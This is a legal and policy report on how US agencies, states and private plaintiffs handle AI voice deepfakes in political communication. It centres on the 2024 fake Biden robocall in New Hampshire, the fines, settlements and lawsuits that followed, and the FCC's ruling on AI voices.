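# US agencies and AI deepfakes: how authority is split and what that predicts for general-purpose AI

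## Which agency oversees calls, campaign ads and commerce

A deepfake is audio, an image or a video, made or altered with AI, that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which includes any audio, image or video that AI has made or altered, even a harmless cartoon. Some deepfakes come from tools that do one job, such as copying a voice. Others can come from general-purpose AI, meaning a model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products.

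No single US public body is responsible for deepfakes of politicians. Who can respond to one depends on how the fake reached people, who sent it and whether it sought money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hold most of the federal power, and states, courts and private plaintiffs also have a part. The agencies work mostly with laws that predate the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024), the Congressional Research Service found no federal statute or regulation that specifically addressed AI in political campaigns.

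### What sets each law in motion

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. A case falls outside its mandate if the statute does not cover the person responsible, does not cover the conduct, or does not let the agency order a remedy that would help. It is therefore useful to identify the fact that brings each statute into play.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), now in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, regulates phone calls. It forbids calls to mobile phones that use an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or there is an emergency. Calls made either way are robocalls, and since 2024 the FCC has counted AI-cloned voices as artificial. Home lines have similar protection against artificial and recorded voices, though the FCC may exempt noncommercial calls. The law can apply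 even when nothing is for sale and the message is true, but it doesn't forbid playing a deepfake to people who agreed to the call.

The same section of the Code contains the caller ID law, which Congress passed in 2010 and widened in 2018 to cover text messages. It bans spoofing, which means showing a false number on the recipient's caller ID, when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. This ban also does not depend on the voice, so someone who fakes a senator's voice but shows their own number does not violate it.

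The Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA) bans two kinds of impersonation, in a section the U.S. Code lists as *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021). Since 1976, candidates for federal office and their employees and agents have been barred from pretending to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Since 2002, everyone has been barred from pretending to speak for a candidate or party to solicit contributions. Someone with no tie to any campaign who fakes a candidate's voice to hurt them, without asking for money, violates neither ban.

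Section 5 of the FTC Act, codified as *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The ban on deception is very broad, but it applies only to conduct in or affecting commerce, and how far "commerce" covers political activity is contested.

None of these laws is triggered by the use of AI. Using AI doesn't exempt a scammer from them, as the FEC indicated in 2024 when it called its misrepresentation ban "technology neutral". But they also don't cover a fake just because AI made it easy to produce and convincing. An agency can act under them only if the fake involves a call, a candidate, a request for money or a trade.

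### The three agencies

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and gave it power over communication by wire and radio, which now extends "from satellites to smart phones" (Supreme Court, *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*, 2026). The FCC licenses broadcasters and enforces both the TCPA and the caller ID law. It can write rules, issue rulings on what the communications laws mean, and assess fines, but it cannot collect a fine on its own. Two of its five seats were open in August 2026, according to Coats's *Carr Aide Thumann Severs Gets FCC Commissioner Nomination* (2026), and both were still open at the nominee's hearing that November. Senators at that hearing also wanted the president to renominate the one remaining Democrat (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations*, 2026).

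The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the Federal Election Campaign Act. The act and the FEC's regulations cover messages that call for the election or defeat of a federal candidate or solicit funds, plus some ads that merely refer to a candidate in the period before an election. Such ads often have to carry a disclaimer saying who is behind them. The Congressional Research Service notes that these disclaimer requirements appear to apply to AI-made ads too, but do not require any mention of AI. Campaigns' choices of technology are mostly unregulated. The FEC has six seats and needs four members to make official decisions. It still had too few in early December 2026, when a Senate vote on two nominees was imminent, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). With enough members, it can write rules, issue advisory opinions and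 approve enforcement actions, which may lead to civil penalties.

The FTC has the widest subject matter of the three. Its two stated missions are protecting competition and protecting consumers, and deepfakes fall under the second. It can seek injunctions, restitution and, in some cases, civil penalties. It can also write trade regulation rules, which define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. Section 5 excludes certain businesses, including banks and common carriers. A common carrier is a company, such as a traditional phone network, that offers to carry anyone's traffic. The common carrier exclusion is one of the boundaries between the FTC's authority and the FCC's.

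The FTC also has five seats, but vacancies hamper it much less than they do the FEC, because the *Federal Trade Commission Act* lets the remaining commissioners exercise all of the commission's powers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave the president more control over the commissioners by allowing their dismissal at will, overturning a 90-year-old precedent (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*, 2026). A few months later the president nominated Christopher Mufarrige, one of the agency's own directors, as a commissioner (Appel, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*, 2026).

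### What states and private people can do

State attorneys general can enforce the federal phone laws without waiting for the FCC. Under the TCPA, they can sue in federal court if they have reason to believe there is a pattern or practice of illegal calls to their state's residents. They can ask the court to stop the calls and claim $500 for each violation, or up to three times as much if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. The caller ID law lets states sue for civil penalties and does not require a pattern.

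A state that sues under the TCPA must send the FCC its complaint, normally in advance, and the FCC may join the case. If the FCC has already brought a civil action under its rules, no state may sue the same defendant under the TCPA over the same violations while that action is pending. In practice, states and the FCC tend to cooperate. In *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Akin Gump (2024) counted 48 state attorneys general who had agreements to cooperate with the FCC on robocalls.

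Attorneys general and local prosecutors can also use their own states' laws on fraud, consumer protection and elections, and the TCPA expressly leaves them free to use general state statutes in state court. A secretary of state or an election board usually runs a state's elections, including those for federal office. These officials can publicly correct a false message about an election, handle complaints where state law gives them that job, and pass evidence to prosecutors. The federal statutes give them no special role, although a state may designate an official other than its attorney general to bring TCPA suits.

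The TCPA gives private individuals their one strong federal remedy. A person can sue over an illegal robocall for an injunction and for actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court may triple the award for a willful or knowing violation. The caller ID law contains no equivalent. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 either; they can only report a deception to the FTC, which may or may not act. Anyone may file a complaint under FECA, but it goes to the FEC. A politician whose voice someone has cloned may do better under state law, such as defamation law.

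### The tools

Agencies use several instruments that differ considerably in legal force, and rulemaking is the strongest. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and adopts a final rule that binds everyone within its scope. The FCC's robocall rules, *Delivery restrictions* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), were made this way. They restate the TCPA's ban and add detailed requirements, such as the kind of consent a telemarketer must obtain.

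An agency can issue a declaratory ruling to clarify how an existing law applies, which is simpler and much faster than writing a new rule. The FCC released its ruling on AI voices eight days after its chair announced the plan, and the ruling took effect immediately. In a declaratory ruling, however, the agency can only interpret the words Congress already wrote.

An interpretive rule is an agency's published reading of a law, and it lacks the force of a new rule. The FEC issued one in September 2024 to confirm that its misrepresentation ban covers communications made with AI. The FTC can also issue them, under the U.S. Code's *Unfair or deceptive acts or practices rulemaking proceedings*. People can violate only the underlying statute, so an interpretive rule cannot extend the law to anyone the statute does not cover.

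The FCC's power to fine is weaker than it looks. To fine someone, the commission first issues a notice of apparent liability, which states the facts and the law the person appears to have broken. It must issue the notice within one year of an ordinary TCPA violation, or within four years of an intentional violation or spoofing. The person can respond in writing. If the commission is not persuaded, it issues a forfeiture order, which is a formal finding that the person owes a fine.

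An FCC fine may never be collected. In *FCC v. AT&T* the Supreme Court considered orders of roughly $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon over their customers' location data. The companies argued that the FCC had punished them without a jury. The Court disagreed, 8–1, because the orders did not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets, no interest builds up, and the commission may not hold an unpaid order against the recipient in its other proceedings. To get the money, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case from scratch, before a jury if the defendant wants one. The department may also decide not to sue. The Congressional Research Service, in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), thinks that more recipients may now decline to pay and wait to see whether the department sues.

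Some cases end before trial in a consent settlement. The agency drops its claim in exchange for agreed terms, typically a payment and promises about future conduct. The settlement binds only the party that signed it, though competitors may adjust their own conduct in response.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines whether a state can add protections that Congress left out. Sometimes Congress settles the question in the statute. The TCPA, for instance, preserves state laws that set stricter requirements for artificial or recorded voice messages within the state, or that ban them. Congress did not extend that protection to state laws on spoofing, even though the caller ID law is part of the same section.

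### One voice in four channels

Suppose someone clones the voice of a senator running for re-election and has the clone "admit" that she plans to cut veterans' benefits. The maker sends the clip as a robocall to 10,000 mobile phones, without consent and with her office's number on the caller ID. The same clip runs in a TV ad and appears as an unpaid post on social media. The maker also has the cloned voice ask for donations, emails that recording to her supporters, and keeps the money.

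| Use of the cloned voice | TCPA and caller ID law | FECA's misrepresentation ban | Section 5 of the FTC Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall with a false number | Both apply | Only if a rival candidate or a rival's agent is behind it | Disputed |
| TV ad | Neither applies | Only if a rival candidate or a rival's agent is behind it | Disputed |
| Social media post | Neither applies | Only if a rival candidate or a rival's agent is behind it | Disputed |
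| Fake fundraising email | Neither applies | Applies, whoever sent it | Probably applies, since the sender takes money by deceit |

The robocall exposes its maker to by far the most liability, at least on paper. At $500 a call, recipients of 10,000 calls could claim $5 million, or $15 million if a court found the violation willful and tripled every award. The FCC can also fine spoofing up to $10,000 per violation, which could in theory total $100 million if each call counts separately. A maker with no campaign ties who put the same words in a social media post would face none of this liability.

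Who made the clip also matters. If the rival's media consultant made it on the rival's behalf, FECA's ban becomes relevant to the robocall, the ad and the post. If a graduate student made it on their own, no federal agency clearly has authority over the post, and the senator is left with state law and whatever the platform chooses to do. A jurisdictional gap exists when no public body stops or remedies a harm like this, whether because every agency's mandate leaves the harm out or because an agency that has the power does not use it.

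## The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urging them to skip the primary and "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the message and paid someone to clone Biden's voice. The FCC, New Hampshire's prosecutors and the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that promotes voting, took legal action over the calls, with very different results.

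### How Kramer made the calls

Kramer admits most of what happened. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the rest from emails, subpoenas and a recorded interview. On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that phones lists of people and plays them a recording, for a Sunday-night robocall. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew AI tools. Just over an hour later, the magician sent back two versions of the finished recording. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 through Venmo.

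The script had the fake Biden dismiss Republican tactics as "malarkey", a word Kramer included because Biden is known for it. The voice then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," which falsely implied that people who voted in January could not vote again in November.

Kramer also wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire number, because people there would be more likely to answer it, and one with a link to Biden. Biden was not on the primary ballot, so his supporters were running a write-in campaign. Kramer looked up their committee in the FEC's public filings and used its treasurer's phone number. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former state party official. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing line telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

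Sullivan heard from the first confused voter at about 6:17 p.m. on Sunday and had ten more calls by around eight. She left a dinner to deal with them. On Monday morning she reported the robocall to the state attorney general's office, and she spent the day correcting its message. The last of the 9,581 robocalls had gone out at 7:12 the evening before.

Investigators traced the calls to Kramer, although he had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. A group run by phone companies to trace illegal calls led them to Lingo Telecom, a Texas phone company that had put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer. Life shares an owner with Voice Broadcasting, which had used Life's equipment to place the calls. On February 7, Life answered an FCC subpoena and identified Kramer as the client. The magician told his story to NBC News later that month,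 and Kramer publicly took responsibility three days afterward.

### The company behind the voice

The magician made the recording with software from Eleven Labs, which sells voice-cloning tools online. The FCC named the company in its order but took no action against it, and the League did not sue it.

No agency appears to have had the authority to hold Eleven Labs responsible. The caller ID law applies to whoever causes a false number to appear, and the TCPA applies to whoever makes an illegal call or has an agent make it. The FCC's rules on verifying callers apply to phone companies. Eleven Labs only sold access to a program that a customer used to make an audio file. FECA's ban on misrepresentation would not apply to a software company with no tie to a campaign and no part in raising money.

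The FTC comes closest to having authority over Eleven Labs, because selling software is plainly commerce. But it would have needed to show that Eleven Labs itself had acted unfairly or deceptively, for instance by misleading people about its safeguards. One customer's misuse of the product would not prove that.

### The FCC's $6 million fine

The FCC proposed a $6 million fine for Kramer in May 2024. He confirmed by email that he had received the notice but did not otherwise respond, so in September the commission issued a forfeiture order for the full amount. One commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the FCC, wrote in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2024) that he had voted for the proposed fine.

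The FCC fined Kramer for using a false phone number. The spoofing ban also requires bad intent, and the FCC found that Kramer meant to defraud voters of their chance to vote, and to harm both the voters and Sullivan, whose phone he knew would ring all evening. The commission did not need to find a voter who had believed the message and stayed home, because the caller ID law, unlike ordinary fraud, does not require that anyone relied on the lie.

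The FCC treated the cloned voice only as evidence of Kramer's intent and as one of its reasons for increasing the fine. He would have committed the same violation if he had hired a human impressionist, but not if he had sent the same recording from his own number.

The FCC did not accuse Kramer of breaking the TCPA, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) noted. Neither of the fines proposed in the case was based on the AI voice, according to the law firm Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024). The commission's ruling that AI voices count as artificial came out on February 8, after the calls, but the TCPA has always covered prerecorded voices too, and Kramer's message was a recording. The FCC later told Congress, in *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information*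 (2025), that he had called people without the consent he needed. The FCC could therefore have brought a TCPA case, and its order did not explain why it didn't.

The FCC starts at $1,000 for each spoofed call in cases like this. It doubled that to $2,000 because Kramer had acted deliberately, caused substantial harm and behaved egregiously. It then multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, which came to $6 million. The staff didn't check every call because that takes time and the commission thought the total was already large enough to punish and deter.

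2 × $1,000 × 3,000 = $6,000,000

The fine works out to about $626 for each of the 9,581 calls. The FCC's rules at the time allowed up to $14,067 per violation, or roughly $135 million in total, so the commission imposed less than a twentieth of the theoretical maximum.

### Lingo's settlement

Lingo's case was about STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which phone companies digitally vouch for the caller ID on the calls they carry. A company can give a call one of three grades. An A means the company knows its customer and has established that the customer may use the number shown. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified the number. A C means it has no relationship with the caller.

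Lingo gave 3,978 of the fake Biden calls an A, the highest grade in the system built to expose spoofed calls. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024) on the settlement, Lingo relied on a certificate in which Life promised to check its own customers' numbers, on some earlier research into Life, and on 16 years of doing business with it. Lingo did nothing else to check whether Life's customer had the right to use Sullivan's number.

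In May 2024 the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million. In August the company settled for $1 million, about $251 for each call it had vouched for, and agreed to appoint a compliance officer and check callers more strictly. Lingo admitted the facts about how it had graded the calls, but only for the settlement and the FCC's own civil enforcement.

The FCC had much more leverage over Lingo than over Kramer. On February 6, 16 days after the calls, it ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told other US phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. A phone company cannot stay in business if other networks refuse its calls. Kramer held no license and ran no network, so the FCC had nothing comparable to threaten him with.

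### The criminal trial

New Hampshire relied on its criminal law. In May 2024 the attorney general announced charges against Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanor. Cases from several counties went to a single trial in Belknap County in June 2025, with 11 counts of each offense. Kramer faced decades in prison if convicted.

He did not deny arranging the calls. According to the Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*, he testified that he had wanted to give the country a wake-up call about AI in campaigns. He recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year." He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional first place on the calendar, but the state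 held its January vote anyway.

Both arguments have problems. Biden won the straw poll as a write-in candidate and the party eventually seated the state's delegates, so the vote had consequences. A person who wants to warn the public about fake calls does not usually try to hide that he made one. The morning after the calls, Kramer sent the magician a link to a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh" and said nothing in public for weeks.

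The jury acquitted him on all 22 counts on June 13, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Juries do not give reasons, so it's unclear which argument, if either, persuaded them. The verdict meant that prosecutors had failed to prove these particular crimes beyond a reasonable doubt, and it did not settle whether the calls were lawful.

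### The League's lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer, Lingo and Life in federal court in March 2024, and later added Voice Broadcasting as a defendant. They brought one claim under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, one under the TCPA, and two under New Hampshire election laws. Those laws require recorded political messages to disclose who is behind them and forbid callers to misrepresent where a political call comes from.

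The voting rights claim was the most novel. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting, or attempting to do so. The call made no open threat, but the plaintiffs argued that it implicitly threatened people with losing their vote in November if they voted on Tuesday. Life and Voice Broadcasting asked the court to dismiss the case. The court refused, finding that the call could plausibly count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce. All three voters had recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway, but this didn't defeat their claim because the act covers attempts.

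Courts disagree about whether private plaintiffs may sue under section 11(b), because the act does not expressly allow it. A federal court in Washington state found an implied right to sue in 2023, and one in Alabama found none in 2025. Also in 2025, a federal appeals court considered a neighboring section of the act and concluded that Congress had meant to leave enforcement to the US attorney general. In the New Hampshire case, the Justice Department argued in mid-2024 that private plaintiffs like the League could sue. It did so in a statement of interest, which the government files to give its view on a lawsuit without becoming a party.

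In March 2025, the plaintiffs agreed to drop their claims against Lingo. In May, Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a settlement that the court made binding through a *Consent Judgment* (2025). They acknowledged that Kramer's robocall had the potential to intimidate voters, and they paid no damages. They promised to obtain a signed statement for every caller ID that a client wants to use and to have an employee listen to each recording before any calls go out. If employees do listen to the recordings, that could do more to stop the next fake than any of the fines, because anyone who played Kramer's recording would have heard what sounded like President Biden telling people not to vote.

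Kramer never appeared in court for the lawsuit. In August 2024 the court entered a default against him, so it treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) recommended judgment against him on all four claims. His criminal acquittal did not prevent this, because the lawsuit involved different laws and a lower standard of proof. The court issued its judgment on November 21, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

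The TCPA provides $500 for each violation, and the two state laws provide $1,000 each. Saint-Marc tripled the $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly and willfully.

($500 + $1,000 + $1,000) × 3 = $7,500

Three voters won $7,500 each, or $22,500 in total. Only a fifth of that came under the TCPA, the federal robocall law, and the rest came under state election law. The same award for each of the 9,581 calls would have totaled nearly $72 million, but only three recipients sued.

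The court also banned Kramer from repeating what he did anywhere in the country. The plaintiffs had asked for an order telling him to obey the relevant statutes, but Saint-Marc considered this too vague and listed specific acts instead. One item on her list goes further than the TCPA, which requires the consent of the person receiving a recorded call. The injunction forbids Kramer to send autodialed election calls with a doctored recording unless the person whose words he is faking has agreed. It applies only to Kramer, and the court can punish him for contempt if he violates it.

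The League of Women Voters overstated the judgment's importance by calling it a critical precedent. Nobody argued Kramer's side, and Saint-Marc assumed, without deciding, that private people can sue under the Voting Rights Act. The damages came entirely from the other three claims, so the plaintiffs would have won the same amount without the Voting Rights Act claim. The earlier ruling against Life and Voice Broadcasting is likely to be more useful to future plaintiffs, because those companies contested whether a deceptive robocall can amount to voter intimidation.

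### Why the FCC's fine remains unpaid

Kramer told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he would not pay the three voters. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote. But the court had entered the default ten months before the acquittal, so the acquittal does not explain why he defaulted. He had also refused to pay the FCC.

The plaintiffs can ask the court to enforce its $22,500 judgment against him. The FCC's $6 million order, however, is only the agency's view of what he owes, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed that people in his position can ignore such an order until the government sues.

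The dispute in that case, *FCC v. AT&T*, was over the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in civil suits over more than $20. In 2024 the Court had relied on it to strike down fines that the Securities and Exchange Commission imposed through an in-house process. The SEC could take the money out of a person's wages without a jury ever deciding whether the person had broken the law. AT&T and Verizon argued that the FCC's fines had the same defect. Two appeals courts had split on the question, one ruling for AT&T and the other against Verizon.

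Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Seventh Amendment does not fix the stage at which a jury must hear a case, as long as it can do so before anyone has to pay. An FCC order meets this condition because it does not force anyone to pay. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the amendment but dissented because he would have refunded the companies, which had paid believing they had to.

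The recipient of a forfeiture order can still pay and appeal, but judges then review the FCC's record without a jury. A recipient who waits to be sued may contest both the FCC's facts and its reading of the law at trial. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) explains that some lower courts had previously limited these trials to the facts. The firm thinks the FCC still has considerable practical leverage, because its investigations are long and costly and companies often prefer to settle. That argument is persuasive for a company like Lingo, which has to deal with the FCC for as long as it carries calls, but much less so for Kramer.

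Kramer had refused to pay well before the ruling. The FCC sent his case to the Justice Department in December 2024. A year later, his fine was one of ten in the FCC's report to Congress on unpaid robocall and spoofing fines it had referred to the department, the oldest from August 2018. Nobody had collected any money for violations of the robocall and caller ID laws in 2024. No suit to make Kramer pay appears in that list or in the Associated Press' account, and the department has until late September 2029 to bring one.

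The government has very strong evidence of the spoofing itself, since Kramer told investigators that using Sullivan's number was "a deliberate move by me". It would still have to convince a jury that he meant to defraud or cause harm, and he would presumably say, as he did to the jury in Belknap County, that he was trying to help. Unlike the prosecutors there, the government would not have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

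The larger uncertainty is whether the department will choose to pursue a case. According to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), enforcement in contested cases depends in practice on the department's decision. The Congressional Research Service adds that the department will weigh the evidence, its resources and its competing priorities.

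The unpaid order has had one practical effect. Saint-Marc cited the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence that Kramer had acted willfully, which was the basis for tripling the voters' damages. It is unclear whether other courts will keep relying on FCC findings this way, now that the Supreme Court has said they carry no weight in the government's own collection suits.

### Whether the FEC or the FTC could have acted

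The FEC could have acted if Kramer had made the calls for a rival campaign. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman who was challenging Biden for the nomination. FECA bans candidates and their agents from misrepresenting themselves as speaking for an opponent. That ban would have been directly relevant if Phillips's campaign had ordered the calls, because the message damaged Biden in a federal primary.

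The known facts suggest that Kramer was not acting for the Phillips campaign. He said the campaign did not know about the robocall and had hired him to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. The campaign also denied involvement. Working for a candidate on one job does not make someone the candidate's agent in other work. FECA's ban on fake fundraising did not apply either, because the call did not solicit money. So the FEC had no clear power over a robocall that imitated the president and told people not to vote in a federal primary.

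The FTC would have had difficulty showing that the robocall involved commerce. Kramer sold nothing to the voters and asked them only to stay away from the polls. The FTC could have pointed out that he paid for the recording and the calls, and that Voice Broadcasting and Life sell calling services. But Section 5 cases are usually about deceiving people to get their money or business, which Kramer did not do. If the recording had ended with a request for a donation, the FEC would have had authority over Kramer and the FTC would have had a much stronger case.

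The FCC did not have this difficulty, because Kramer had used the phone. In her statement on the FCC's order, Jessica Rosenworcel, then its chair, contrasted his calls with the AI-altered images of Donald Trump that Ron DeSantis's campaign had circulated the previous summer. She disapproved of those too, but wrote that the New Hampshire incident "involved a phone call—and that means this agency has a role".

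## The FCC's ruling on AI voices in robocalls

On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC released a ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). The FCC fined Kramer for using a false phone number, but the ruling concerns the voice, so it can also apply to someone who clones a politician's voice and calls from their own number.

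The FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, before the New Hampshire calls, and wrote at the time that voice cloning appeared to fall under the existing law. In mid-January 2024, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this. No commenter disagreed, and the commissioners, including Carr, adopted the ruling unanimously.

### How the FCC read the statute

The TCPA restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", but Congress defined neither term. In its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a voice is artificial if no person is speaking the words. Cloning software simulates a human voice, so its output is artificial even if it sounds exactly like a real person. Someone who plays an AI-made recording to people over the phone is also using a prerecorded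 voice.

Kramer's robocall fits both descriptions. The ruling makes more difference for software that holds a conversation, because such software composes each reply during the call instead of playing a recording. The FCC expected some businesses to argue that a program like this is equivalent to a live agent, and it refused to allow an exception. It applied the reasoning of its 2020 ruling on soundboards, which let a call center worker press buttons to play recorded clips. In that ruling, the FCC decided that the TCPA still covered those calls even though a worker chose the clips.

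The commission also cited *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), in which the federal appeals court for the western states described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". This supports the FCC less than it seems to, because the court did not need the remark about AI to reach its decision. The case was about marketing texts, and the court held that an ordinary text message has no voice.

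The FCC's reasoning is harder to apply when a person speaks live through software that makes them sound like a senator, because a human is saying the words, though not in their own voice. The ruling covers technology that makes it appear that a real person is speaking on the call, so the FCC would probably consider this voice artificial too, but a court might disagree.

The FCC's ruling applies whether or not a call is deceptive. When Congress passed the TCPA in 1991, it found that people consider automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whatever the message and whoever sends it.

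As before, the FCC, state attorneys general and anyone who receives an illegal call can enforce the law. According to the FCC's press release (2024), states can now act against the use of the AI voice itself, where previously they had to target the fraud behind the call. This helps in political cases, because a state doesn't have to prove that a voter believed the message.

### AI robocalls are still legal with consent

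The ruling allows AI voices in robocalls to people who have agreed to receive them, although the press release had the headline "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal" and Fortune (2024), among other outlets, reported a ban. A candidate can clone their own voice, or use a wholly synthetic one, and call everyone who has agreed to such calls. The FCC acknowledged in the ruling that some AI calls may be neither deceptive nor annoying, and left people to choose whether to receive them.

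The type of consent required depends on the message. For a sales call, the FCC's rules require a signed agreement, on paper or electronic, that clearly tells the person they are agreeing to automated sales calls. A company can't make signing a condition of buying something. Other calls need only "prior express consent", which can be oral. The FCC has generally treated giving someone your phone number as consent to calls from them, but a campaign that buys a list of numbers from a data broker doesn't get consent that way. People can withdraw consent by any reasonable method, and the caller must comply within ten business days.

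The rules in the eCFR also differ by type of phone line:

| Line called | Political or other noncommercial call in an AI voice | Sales call in an AI voice |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | Consent | Written consent |
| Home landline | No consent for up to three calls in 30 days, with an opt-out; consent beyond that | Written consent |
| Emergency lines, and patients' rooms in hospitals and care homes | Consent | Written consent |
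| Ordinary business landline | No consent | No consent under the TCPA |

Genuine emergency calls need no consent on any line. Charities and healthcare providers also have looser rules for some of their calls. Ordinary office phones, in the last row of the table, aren't among the kinds of line listed in the TCPA's consent requirements.

Mobile phones have a few narrow exemptions of their own. Delivery companies can make automated calls about a package, banks can warn customers of possible fraud, and hospitals can remind patients of appointments. A delivery company, for example, can normally make only one call or send one text per package, must keep a call to about a minute and can't include advertising. Political calls to mobile phones have no such exemption.

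### What the landline exemption means for political calls

A campaign can call a home landline with a recorded or AI voice without prior consent. The FCC's rule exempts calls "not made for a commercial purpose" if the caller makes no more than three to that line within any 30 consecutive days and honors requests to stop. The limit applies separately to each caller, so if 20 groups call about a Senate race, a household could lawfully receive 60 such calls in 30 days.

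The exemption applies whether or not the message is true. If Kramer had called only landlines, named himself at the start and included a working opt-out, the TCPA would not have required him to get anyone's consent to play a fake Biden voice telling people not to vote. He would still have broken the caller ID law by using Kathy Sullivan's number, and state law and the Voting Rights Act would also have applied.

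The most useful protection landline users have is the rule that callers must identify themselves, and following it would have spoiled the deception. Any artificial or recorded message must begin by clearly identifying the person or organization responsible for the call, and must give their phone number. Exempt calls must also offer an automated way to opt out within two seconds of the identification. People who want to deceive voters are unlikely to comply, but failing to do so breaks the FCC's rules even if their message is a half-truth.

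In 2024 the FCC proposed to define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them, while protecting uses that help people with disabilities use the phone. As of July 2026, the identification rules still did not mention AI or require callers to disclose it. Most American adults now live in homes without a landline, so the mobile phone rules matter much more for most voters.

### Fakes that the ruling does not reach

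The ruling, like the TCPA, does not apply to TV ads or online posts. The FCC's separate plan for broadcast ads would not have covered online posts either. Voice calls within an internet app probably fall outside the ruling too, because the TCPA's restrictions apply to telephone lines and to numbers assigned to phone services.

The ruling also does not cover human callers, even those who read a script written by AI or imitate the president's voice, or most text messages. Two commissioners mentioned texts in their statements supporting the ruling, but the TCPA generally reaches a text only if the sender uses an autodialer. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns normally text from lists of voters, often with a volunteer or worker clicking "send", so their equipment falls outside the definition.

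Joe Shields petitioned the FCC in May 2026 to rule that a system is an autodialer if a person's only job is to click a button that sends thousands of texts an hour. He and others think the clicking is a sham. The FCC asked for comments on his petition in September. If it agreed with him, many campaign texts would need consent, whether or not AI wrote them.

### The same law without AI: Wohl and Burkman

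The TCPA applied to deceptive political robocalls well before voice cloning. In the summer of 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, conservative political operatives, sent recorded calls to tens of thousands of people, many of them in majority-Black areas. The recording falsely warned that if people voted by mail, the police could use their details to find old warrants and credit card companies could use them to collect debts. The woman in the recording named an organization that Wohl and Burkman had founded, and the calls showed Burkman's own phone number.

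The FCC could not easily have used the caller ID law against the two men, because they had not faked a number. It used the TCPA instead, because the calls were recorded and went to mobile phones without the recipients' consent. In 2023 the commission fined the men and Burkman's firm about $5.1 million for 1,141 calls. Geoffrey Starks, then a commissioner, cited the fine in his statement on the FCC's AI voice ruling as a precedent for dealing with voter suppression.

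1,141 × $4,500 = $5,134,500

The FCC fined Wohl and Burkman more than twice the $2,000 a call that it later imposed on Kramer, though Kramer's total was larger because the staff checked more of his calls. Courts have also gone further against Wohl and Burkman than against Kramer. They pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio, where a judge ordered them to spend 500 hours registering voters. A federal judge in New York found in 2023 that they had violated the Voting Rights Act and other civil rights laws, and they agreed the next year to pay up to $1.25 million.

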